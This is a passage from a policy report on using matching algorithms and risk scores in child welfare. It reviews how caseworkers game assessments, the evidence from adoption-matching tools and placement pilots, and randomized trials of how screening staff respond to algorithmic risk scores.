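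The difference between self-interest and advocacy matters most when an agency chooses a remedy. The threat of discipline may stop someone who alters scores to avoid an argument, but it is less likely to stop a caseworker who believes that an honest score would make a child lose her home. The agency needs to give that caseworker an honest way to get the child the same help.

### Whether caseworkers know enough to manipulate

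Highsmith is somewhat reassured that caseworkers know little about other children's rankings. He also cites an estimate that the average caseworker quits after 1.8 years, which leaves little time to learn how to exploit a complicated procedure.

But cutting a list safely requires only a rough idea of how many children are waiting. In Wisconsin, half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned how to game CANS from colleagues and from experience, so the knowledge could survive high turnover. However, CANS may be easier to learn to game than a matching procedure, because staff can see all of its items and find out what rate a set of scores produces. A matching procedure gives less useful feedback, since the children and homes change from day to day.

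Poor information could also make manipulation more harmful. A caseworker who thinks two children are waiting might cut her list to two homes. If four are waiting, other children may take both homes, leaving her child without a placement.

### Practical remedies

The clearest lesson from Wisconsin is to separate foster parents' pay from the scores that a placement model uses. An agency could base pay on a different assessment, done by someone who is not responsible for the placement, and avoid cutting pay as soon as a child improves. A higher basic rate would also help, since low pay was one reason staff gave for raising scores. Staff could still change scores because a treatment center is full, so the form should let them record both what the child needs and what was available.

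Auditing short lists would address the trick in the two-child example. Under serial dictatorship with indifference, Highsmith finds that the only lies that improve the worst case are those that shorten a list but leave at least as many acceptable homes as there are children. An auditor could therefore check whether a caseworker's lists get shorter when many homes are open, and whether she accepts a home for one child after ruling it out for a similar child.

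A caseworker may have an honest reason to submit a short list, for instance if the child uses a wheelchair. The agency could therefore ask caseworkers to rank every eligible home unless they can name a specific fact that makes it unsuitable. Under this rule, the boy's caseworker in the two-child example could no longer be sure of avoiding Home 3, because the algorithm's first choice is always undominated if both parties accept it.

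The agency should finalize the model, its input data and the minimum acceptable score before caseworkers submit their rankings, to limit its own opportunities for manipulation. Someone outside the placement unit could keep a dated copy of the algorithm's rankings. If new facts emerge, such as a foster parent's illness, staff should record the correction and rerun the procedure for all the affected children. Officials could still choose a model whose general tendencies they like, but they could no longer adjust it to change the result for a particular child.

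## What happened when agencies used placement recommendations

No agency appears to have tested combining a caseworker's ranking of foster homes with an algorithm's. Several have used simpler tools that recommend adoptive families, a level of care or, more rarely, particular foster homes. Staff make the decision in each case.

### Pennsylvania's adoption exchange

The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange ranked adoptive families by its compatibility score, which compared a child's recorded characteristics with what each family had said it would accept. The exchange sent recommendations to the child's caseworker, who decided which families to pursue, and a family could still decline.

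*The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange Improves Its Matching Process* (Slaugh, Akan and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 32% of surveyed caseworkers thought the exchange did well at recommending the most suitable families. This figure doesn't measure how often caseworkers followed the recommendations or how the adoptions turned out, but caseworkers who expect poor recommendations may stop reading them.

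A score like this depends on what families report about themselves. Suppose a form asks about ten kinds of special need, and one couple ticks "acceptable" for all ten because they hope to hear about as many children as possible. They get a perfect score for every child. Another couple rules out two needs they know they could not handle, and ranks lower for any child who has them. The caseworker calls the first couple about such a child and learns that they would not take him either. As more families fill in the form this way, a high rank becomes a weaker sign that a family would accept the child.

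Slaugh and colleagues used several years of children's outcomes to design a spreadsheet tool, which the exchange began using. The exchange also began collecting more useful information from families and gave them better reasons to describe their preferences accurately. In the researchers' simulation of the exchange, better information about families' preferences increased the share of children who found adoptive parents. The simulation also supported having one statewide network, and Robinson-Cortés got a similar result for foster placements when he simulated pooling the Los Angeles offices. Both findings depend on how well each model represents the choices of families and staff.

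Highsmith writes that Pennsylvania had abandoned its recommendation system before Slaugh and colleagues set out to reform it. That decision was about the older system, so it is not evidence against the spreadsheet and does not show whether the exchange still uses it.

### Family-Match

Family-Match, a similar tool run by the nonprofit Adoption-Share, scores prospective adoptive families for a child, and caseworkers decide whom to contact. Adoption-Share's founder, Thea Ramirez, is a former social worker who had former researchers from an online dating service design the algorithm. She says it uses science, and not just people's preferences, to predict which adoptions will last.

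A November 2023 Associated Press investigation of Family-Match, based on interviews and on records from state and local agencies, found that the tool had led to few adoptions in the states that tried it. Virginia officials knew of only one from a two-year test. Virginia and Georgia dropped the algorithm after trial runs, though both later resumed working with Adoption-Share. Tennessee abandoned the tool before launch because it did not work with the state's computer system. Some social workers said the tool often led them to families who were unwilling to adopt the child. State officials said they had learned little about how the algorithm worked.

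One adoption in two years is a poor result for a state, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the ranking. Even a very good list could not have produced many adoptions if caseworkers looked up only a few children, but one adoption would be strong evidence against the ranking if they looked up hundreds and telephoned the families at the top. The count also lacks a comparison with similar children whose caseworkers searched in the usual way.

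Florida offers such a comparison, and the result is much more favorable. *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021, since updated) studies an agency covering several Florida counties. In 2018 the agency stopped announcing most children to registered families and waiting for replies. Its caseworkers now use a technology platform to find suitable families and contact them directly. The platform is probably Family-Match, since the paper illustrates this approach with an adoptive father's account from a video that Adoption-Share posted.

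The old method had wasted a lot of effort, and some children attracted almost no families. An adoptions manager told the researchers that her agency dreaded announcing a "cute" young child, because dozens or even hundreds of families might respond. State rules required staff to rate every family that came forward, and families who heard nothing sometimes complained to the governor's office.

Dierks and colleagues followed more than 300 of the agency's children. They used records of nearly 10,000 children across the state to predict how many of the 300 would have found adoptive parents under the usual methods, given their demographics and disabilities. The actual number of adoptions within three years was 44.9% higher than predicted.

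Statewide, 49% of the children who needed this kind of search were adopted within three years of a court ending their parents' rights. A relative increase of 44.9% would bring that figure to 71%. In a second analysis, the agency's children who were still waiting were adopted at a rate 54% higher than comparable children elsewhere. If that difference stayed constant, it would raise the statewide figure to about 65%, a smaller but still large gain.

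It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. The agency may have had more staff than others, or more willing families nearby, and Dierks and colleagues say that such differences, along with gaps in the data, prevent them from crediting the search method alone. Even if the search method caused all of the improvement, the ranking may not have, because a caseworker who telephoned ten families from an alphabetical list would also avoid sorting through hundreds of replies.

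Their mathematical model gives a reason to expect some benefit from letting caseworkers lead the search. Families spend less time on failed inquiries, and in some cases every child and family does at least as well as before. In the model, switching back to family-led search never helps some people without hurting others. But some children can lose from a switch to caseworker-led search. A couple who might once have considered a twelve-year-old can wait for a toddler instead, because they no longer have to spend months on failed inquiries. If families are impatient enough, all the children gain from the switch.

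The difference between Florida and the other states may also come from how much each agency used its tool. The Florida agency has relied on its platform for most of its searches since 2018, while Virginia and Georgia ran trials. Staff who use a new system for a few cases, alongside the old one, have little time to learn which recommendations are worth a call.

An agency thinking of buying such a tool should also consider spending the money on recruiters. Dierks and colleagues cite an experiment with over 1,000 children, in which skilled recruiters from Wendy's Wonderful Kids searched intensively for families. The children they served were 1.7 times as likely to get an adoptive placement as the control group. This evidence is stronger than the Florida estimate because it comes from an experiment with a control group, but the recruiters' work was expensive and depended on grants.

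### Teams and an algorithm in Illinois

In Illinois, an algorithm recommended the level of care a child needed, and multidisciplinary teams made the decisions. *Patterns of Out-of-Home Placement Decision-Making in Child Welfare* (Chor, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) compared 7,816 of these decisions, involving 6,096 children, with the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm used scores from CANS, the needs assessment that some Wisconsin caseworkers altered.

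For children under 16, the team and the algorithm chose the same level of care in 55.7% of decisions. Most of that agreement was on either the least restrictive setting (20.4% of all decisions) or the most restrictive (18.4%), and about 17% was on levels in between. For older teenagers, they agreed in only 37.1% of decisions.

Disagreements were often small and went in both directions. Teams tended to choose a group home for some children whose scores pointed to residential treatment, and the reverse for others. This pattern seems more likely to reflect difficult cases, differences in what the teams knew, or a shortage of beds in one setting or the other than a misplaced cut-off. If a team had always wanted more treatment than the algorithm recommended, or always less, that would suggest the agency had set the cut-off in the wrong place.

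These percentages measure how often staff decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations, not how often staff followed its advice. When a child has severe needs and everyone would choose residential treatment, a team would match the recommendation even without seeing it. To find out how much the recommendation changes decisions, an agency would have to show it to some teams and withhold it from others.

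In a follow-up, *Out-of-Home Placement Decision-Making and Outcomes in Child Welfare* (2015), Chor and colleagues used 3,911 placement records to examine how children fared over time. When the team and the algorithm agreed, children's well-being improved in every type of placement. Children the team sent to a less restrictive setting than the algorithm recommended started with milder problems and improved less. Those sent to a more restrictive setting than recommended started with more severe problems, and the evidence that they improved was weaker and less consistent.

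The selective labels problem applies here too. The children on whom the teams and the algorithm disagreed differ from the others in ways that also affect their progress, so their outcomes don't show that the teams should have followed the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm recommends residential treatment for 100 children, and a higher score means worse problems. The team agrees about 60 of them, and their average score falls from 40 to 28 during treatment. It sends the other 40 to specially trained foster parents because their problems are milder, and their average score falls from 25 to 19. The children placed as the algorithm recommended improved by 12 points, twice as much as the others. But the 40 might have improved by only 3 points in residential treatment, because they would have missed living in a family. The team's decisions would then look worse even though it was right about all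 40 children.

Adjusting for the children's starting scores would remove part of the problem, since children with milder problems have less room to improve, but it would not account for placement reasons that the scores leave out. A team might choose a group home because the residential center is full, in which case the child would probably do worse than a similar child who got a bed there. A team might also choose the group home because a child has run away from the center twice, and a child with that history might do worse in any placement.

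Agreement can also mean that a case is straightforward. When a child's needs are obvious, the team and the algorithm are both likely to choose well, and the child may do well for the same reason. The Illinois results support taking a second look when the two disagree, but they do not show which was right.

### When staff cannot follow the recommendation

Staff sometimes have to reject a recommendation they would otherwise accept. Saxena and colleagues found that staff overrode some placement recommendations because of policy or law. For example, a girl's scores might point to a therapeutic foster home, but her grandmother has come forward and the agency has to consider the grandmother first. Or a brother and sister might get recommendations for different levels of care, although the agency must try to keep them together.

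If an agency records all of these cases as overrides, it will underestimate how far its staff trust the tool. For example, staff might have followed 60 of 100 recommendations. If a law or policy ruled out the recommendation in 25 of the other 40 cases, staff followed 60 of the 75 they were free to follow, or 80%. If no suitable bed was available in another ten cases, the figure rises to 60 of 65, or 92%. Training staff to trust the algorithm would then be a waste of time, since they chose to reject only five recommendations.

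The outcome of a forced override is weak evidence about the caseworker's judgment. It can still help evaluate a tool, because her private opinion of the child affects the decision less. But comparing these children with others is imperfect, since a child with a willing grandmother has an advantage that many others lack.

### Matching children with foster homes in Kansas and Indiana

Tools that rank individual foster homes are the most similar to the algorithm in Highsmith's procedures, but the least is known about their results. In Kansas, the private foster-care contractor TFI Family Services developed one called Every Child a Priority. It compares a child's needs with what the available foster homes can offer and suggests the best fits, and staff make the final choice. No published trial seems to have compared children placed with the tool's help to similar children placed without it. Without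 one, it is hard to tell whether the tool caused any rise in the share of placements that last, or whether something else did, such as the contractor recruiting more foster parents that year.

Indiana began building a matching algorithm on 30 September 2026, as Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reported on 1 December. The state's Department of Child Services has a $600,000 federal grant for the three-year pilot. The algorithm will find patterns in past placements that went well and use them to suggest new matches. Staff will review the matches and can override any they consider unsuitable. The pilot has no results yet.

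Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, described current placement decisions as unstructured and intuitive. She expects the tool to use artificial intelligence eventually, but the department's rules on confidential information limit this. She also promised safeguards to make its predictions fair and safe. Local advocates have raised concerns about bias, privacy and the need for human oversight.

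The pilot may help even if its rankings are no better than a caseworker's. Staff at The Villages, a nonprofit that places children for the state, search for homes by reading through a large spreadsheet, and the nonprofit's chief executive hopes the tool will let them work faster. In 2025, 228 Indiana children spent more than 23 hours in a department office. If staff could list suitable homes in minutes, they could start calling foster parents earlier in the day, and some children in that position might be placed by evening.

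However, a faster search does not increase the number of foster homes. Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living away from their families in October 2026, slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. The state should measure how long searches take separately from how long placements last. Otherwise, it could credit a tool with better matches when the tool only sped up the search, or judge a tool that improves matches a failure because children are still sleeping in offices.

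Indiana also plans to let foster parents see the match results, which could affect the outcomes the algorithm predicts. A couple who see that a boy is a poor match might turn him down, or take him but give up sooner when he misbehaves. The placement would then fail partly because of the prediction, and training a model on that result would reinforce the prediction. Showing foster parents the facts behind a match, without the score, would reduce this risk.

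### The federal grants

Indiana's money comes from a program that the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced in May 2026. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) traces the program to President Trump's 2025 executive order on Fostering the Future for American Children and Families (number 14359). The order directs ACF to expand states' use of technology in child welfare, including predictive analytics.

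According to StateScoop, the other nine recipients are Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the Muscogee (Creek) Nation and the District of Columbia. Each gets roughly $600,000 over three years, or about $200,000 a year. That might pay for one or two analysts, but it would cover little of the cost if an agency also had to replace its case-management system.

ACF will fund other uses of predictive analytics besides matching children with families. Its notice inviting applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (Administration for Children and Families, 2026), lists seven areas of particular interest. One is improving placement stability by comparing children's strengths and needs with families' characteristics. Others include finding and keeping foster and adoptive homes, screening calls to child-abuse hotlines, flagging high-risk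 investigations and balancing staff workloads.

The public plans of the recipients are mostly too general to show which of them will build a matching tool:

- Indiana is the only one with a clearly reported plan to match children with foster families. Even there, the first official statement, Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), described predictive risk models and did not mention matching.
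- Nebraska will build a statewide system called Right Home, Right Time on TRACK. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) lists placement among the decisions it should inform, along with intervention, reunification and services, but describes no ranking of homes.
- Oklahoma wants to spot trends earlier and connect families with support, according to Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026). Officials there also say the technology will not replace professionals' judgment, but they have not announced a matching tool.
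- For the other seven, the federal summary in OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a shared aim of recognizing families who might benefit from earlier help, which is a use for risk scores.

Unlike the states that used Family-Match, Nebraska plans to build and maintain its own system, without an outside vendor or proprietary software. Its staff should then be able to find out why a recommendation changed, which officials in some of the Family-Match states could not easily do. But Nebraska will depend on keeping the few people who understand the system.

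The benefits ACF describes also have more to do with risk scores than with matching. ACF hopes that agencies will use predictions to identify low-risk families whose children can safely stay at home, and high-risk cases that need quick attention. If fewer children entered care, caseworkers would have more homes to choose from, but they would be no better at telling which one suits a particular child.

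The grant conditions reflect the same emphasis. They require recipients to monitor their models, reconsider each variable's weight, and check whether their risk thresholds suit the local area, including when staff should be able to make "clinical overrides". A threshold makes sense for deciding which families to investigate, but an agency that ranks foster homes would have to decide for itself what counts as an override. For example, a caseworker who chooses the second home on the list because the first did not answer the telephone is not overriding the ranking.

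Recipients must also evaluate their projects and share what they learn in monthly online meetings and one in-person meeting each year. Indiana's evaluation could produce the first good evidence on matching if it compares similar children placed with and without the tool. ACF's ban on spending the money on activities related to diversity, equity and inclusion, including research, may complicate the work. The ban applies only to the extent that the law and court orders permit. An agency that wants to test whether its matching model makes more mistakes for Black children than for white children should ask ACF in writing whether the grant can pay for the test.

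## How child-welfare staff respond to an algorithm's score

No one appears to have run a randomized trial of how caseworkers respond to a ranking of foster homes. The best evidence on how child-welfare staff work with algorithms comes from an earlier stage, when they use risk scores to decide whether or how closely to investigate a reported family.

Some of the screening staff's habits probably carry over to placement, because in both jobs staff have to decide what to do when a number contradicts their own view, and whether to look for a mistake in it. The sizes of the effects do not carry over. A screening team makes a yes-or-no decision about one family, while a caseworker compares several homes for one child. A risk score in the middle of the scale may give a team no reason to act, but a ranking always puts one home first, even if the top three are nearly tied. An agency can also reconsider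 a family that is reported again, whereas a home that goes to one child may no longer be open to the next.

### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and chose which families to investigate. They investigated about 30%.

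For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflected the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, which was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score about 76% of the time. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

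Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which come from outside the child-welfare agency. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that can be a sign of maltreatment, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
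| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results, including the 21% fall in injury admissions, meets that standard on its own. All six differences are in the same direction, but the results overlap because one visit can count under several headings.

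Grimon and Mills combined the six outcomes into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). They had chosen the outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. In an analysis they had not planned, the share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children. They found no clear change in how many children entered foster care, but the trial was too small to detect even a large one.

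Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, helps lead the research program that includes the trial. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and took their main outcomes from hospitals, which makes that connection less likely to have affected the results.

### Better choices without following the score

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk. With or without the score, they investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, and the total number of investigations did not rise.

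Suppose a team has time to investigate only one of two families whose children both score 17. The first family has a very long file, but an investigator visited last month and nothing has changed since. In the second, the mother's new boyfriend has just moved in. Without the score, the team might spend most of the meeting on the files and choose the first family because its file is longer. With the score, the team knows at once that both histories are worrying, so it can ask what is new and choose the second. It investigates one of the two families either way, so the investigation rate for children who score 17 stays the same.

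Other results support this explanation. When the team had access to the score, investigators, who did not see it, found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team did not have access. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words that compare present events with the past, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as ones where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes.

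A high score was not always a reason to investigate. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score. State law required an investigation for some allegations and ruled it out for others, whatever the score.

The evidence on inequality is weaker. When staff did not have the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families suffered more harm after the report than other children did. When staff had the score, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but the reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported much stronger statistical support for the reductions, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software error and withdrew it.

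In the trial, seeing the score also greatly changed how often teams investigated Black children with below-median scores. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

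### A trial with supervisors in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The trial gave supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, a risk score alongside the usual case records.

Staff access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, but made little difference for children at lower risk. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

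The fall in later reports probably reflects some real protection, but part of it could occur simply because a child in a foster home no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbor might have reported. Hospital records, as in Colorado, would be a useful check. More placements are also not necessarily better, since removal can harm a child who could have stayed safely at home, and each additional child needs one of the county's foster homes.

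Supervisors in Northampton County seem to have followed the score more directly than the Colorado teams did. This may be because a supervisor can examine any case more closely, while the Colorado teams had to apply legal rules that often mattered more than the family's history when deciding whether to investigate. A placement decision resembles both, since law and the supply of homes limit the caseworker's options, but she can follow a ranking as closely as she likes among the homes that remain.

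### How staff talk about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what staff do with a score during a meeting, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county had recently introduced a similar score from 1 to 20 and was testing it in its own randomized trial. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see the score for some of them. For those reports, the county told teams to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score.

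When the score matched their view, staff took it as confirmation and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question it. This is a weakness, because a score can match a team's view for a bad reason. A family with no record of past contact may get a 1 because the model has little data about it, and a team that already wants to close the case will find that score reassuring.

Staff found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful. One worker called 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. One team was still uncertain after discussing a case, and the score of 8 didn't help. But in that team's county, a score below 9 meant a child had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years. The screen also showed these percentages, but staff discussed only the scores. They seem to have read an 8 as medium risk because it is near the middle of the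 scale.

Staff talked most about scores they disagreed with, usually to explain why they thought the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history, or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and that it lacked context. In one case they closed a report despite a score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these objections were correct, since the model had no information about the new report, but others were guesses about a model that few of the staff understood.

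A high score changed the decision in only two cases. One team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. Another team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation of both reports.

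Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04), but with so few reports, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 for each point on the scale, so the odds of an investigation for a child who scores 15 instead of 5 could be anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher. The staff also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was still new.

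### Fitting the transcripts to the trials

Staff who so rarely change their minds after seeing the score seem unlikely to produce measurable benefits for children. In Douglas County, the score changed two decisions out of 207, or about 1%. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had access to the score for roughly 1,400 reports. If they had reversed 1% of their decisions, the changes would have affected about 14 reports and 23 children. The trial found about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm, so nearly every reversal would have had to protect a child from such harm. That would be implausible even if the reversal rate were doubled to allow for the Douglas County teams that had no score.

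The order of the meeting is a better explanation. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team looked up the score after hearing the allegation and before discussing what to do. In Douglas County, staff looked after they had reached a view, when they had reason to explain away a surprising score. The transcripts could therefore show staff abandoning a decision after seeing the score, but not using the score to reach one. However, looking at the score before the discussion makes staff more likely to anchor on it.

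Access to an algorithm's score may improve staff decisions even when the scores and decisions are only weakly associated. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the association was close to zero, yet access to the score appears to have improved the teams' choices. An agency that checked only whether staff investigated high-scoring families more often would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Chance may also have exaggerated the benefits in that trial, since several results only just reach or miss statistical significance. Douglas County's own trial does not resolve this. Grimon and Mills note that it found some change in investigation rates, but that pandemic disruption and a different method of randomizing prevented it from detecting effects on children.

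The Northampton results are more consistent with the transcripts. Supervisors there acted on the highest scores and changed little for other children. Staff in Douglas County likewise paid attention to extreme scores but dismissed less extreme ones, such as a 12. If caseworkers treat a ranking of homes the same way, they may notice a home with a very low predicted chance of persistence but ignore a difference between 70% and 60%, even though differences of that size could affect more children.

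### Whether staff notice a wrong score

Staff over-rely on an algorithm when they follow its output even though available information shows it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they ignore output that is right. How often staff agree with a score does not measure either mistake, because agreement can be right or wrong.

The most direct way to test whether staff over-rely on a score would be to show them scores that are deliberately too high or too low and see whether their decisions follow. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, rejects that design as unethical because it would knowingly disadvantage some applicants. In child welfare, the same design could leave a child in danger.

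In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives call screeners a score from 1 to 20. A technical fault later caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores, though many were only slightly off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the episode in 2020. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports their finding that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score that was wrong.

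The second finding alone would not show that screeners were catching errors. A screener who never looked at the score might, for example, match 70% of the correct scores, because she and the model respond to the same facts, but only 55% of the wrong ones, which have less to do with the family. The first finding makes this explanation less likely, since it suggests that screeners were using the scores. They probably noticed that some scores did not fit the records. Because many of the errors were small, the episode is weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a score that was badly wrong.

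*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done this work before the tool was introduced. New workers might be relying on the score too much, or sensibly using it to make up for what they don't yet know. To tell which, an agency would have to compare the two groups' decisions in cases where the score was wrong. If new workers do follow wrong scores more often, high turnover would gradually leave an agency with fewer people who can catch errors.

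Grimon and Mills provide some evidence on whether teams rely too little on the score. Among children who scored 20 or would have, those whom teams without access to the score decided not to investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. For teams with access, the figure was only 0.1 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that teams that knew about a score of 20 and still decided not to investigate usually had good reason. Requiring them to investigate every such child would probably have protected few more.

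### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

An algorithm that learns from past decisions can repeat the biases in them, and staff can have their own biases. The most detailed evidence on what happens when staff work with an algorithm comes from Allegheny County, where over half of referrals involve a Black child.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone, using data from August 2016 to July 2018. Under the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions. In interviews, staff said they weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what the tool left out.

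The algorithm predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did, but Cheng and colleagues found that staff were aiming at different outcomes. The county later partly agreed. The first version of the tool predicted both whether a child would be removed to foster care and whether someone would report the child again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county explains that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Some of the staff's apparent errors in 2016 to 2018 were therefore disagreements with a target the county later dropped.

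Rittenhouse and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2020 to study whether the tool changed racial gaps in how referrals were handled. They found that before the tool was introduced, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Rittenhouse's colleagues Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Ethical Analysis*, 2017), so independent confirmation would be valuable.

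The two studies are compatible. An algorithm acting alone can produce a wider gap than staff who see a score, and staff who see a score produce a narrower gap than staff who don't. Critics worried about automation can cite the first comparison, but an agency deciding whether to give its staff a score needs to know how staff perform with and without one.

Most of the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came from the highest scores, where the tool recommends an investigation by default and a supervisor must override it to close the report. A default can narrow the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates by raising the lower rate. Suppose staff investigated 80% of high-scoring Black children and 65% of high-scoring white children before the default, and 90% and 88% after it. The gap falls from 15 points to 2, but the county investigates more families of both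 races. This is an improvement only if staff find children in danger through the additional investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and unnecessary investigations, as judged by later removals, both became less common for Black and white children.

An earlier evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), was less favorable. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. It also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy.

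Results can also differ by group when agencies use a score later in the process. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children, but more often for children from poor families and children at high risk. An agency that checked only for racial gaps would miss the change for poor families.

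None of these figures shows how ranking foster homes would affect racial gaps. The concern in screening is that an agency investigates some families too readily, whereas in placement the child is already in care and the concern is that some children get homes where they are less likely to stay.

### Doing better than staff or doing better than both

The favorable results in Colorado and Northampton County seem to conflict with a lot of other research. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

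Much of the conflict arises because the trials and the meta-analysis make different comparisons. Suppose staff alone make the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the algorithm alone in 80, and staff with the algorithm's score in 76. A trial that compares staff with and without the score would find a benefit. The meta-analysis would count the same result as a loss, because the algorithm alone is right in four more cases. Both randomized trials in child welfare compared staff who had the score with staff who did not, so neither tested the algorithm alone.

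Grimon and Mills tried to estimate how much harm would have followed if the algorithm had chosen which children to investigate. They assumed it would have picked the 30% with the highest scores, the same share that teams investigated. Where the teams and the algorithm would have made the same decision, Grimon and Mills used the harm that actually followed. For children whom only the teams investigated, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favors the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

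Under realistic assumptions, children did slightly better when teams had the score than when the algorithm decided alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that the combination would outperform automation, but their results support only the weaker claim that it probably did no worse than the algorithm alone under assumptions that favor the algorithm. Their evidence on inequality is stronger. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the score.

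They also suggest why their trial might have turned out better than the average in the meta-analysis. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, people are more likely to gain from working with an algorithm when they have more information about the task than it has, and know what their advantage is. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the model did not, and their training made this clear.

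Staff do not always know what information a model uses. In Douglas County, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Similarly, a caseworker ranking foster homes could know that a foster father is ill, wrongly assume that the model includes his illness, and so fail to correct the ranking.

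## A procedure that relies on neither ranking alone

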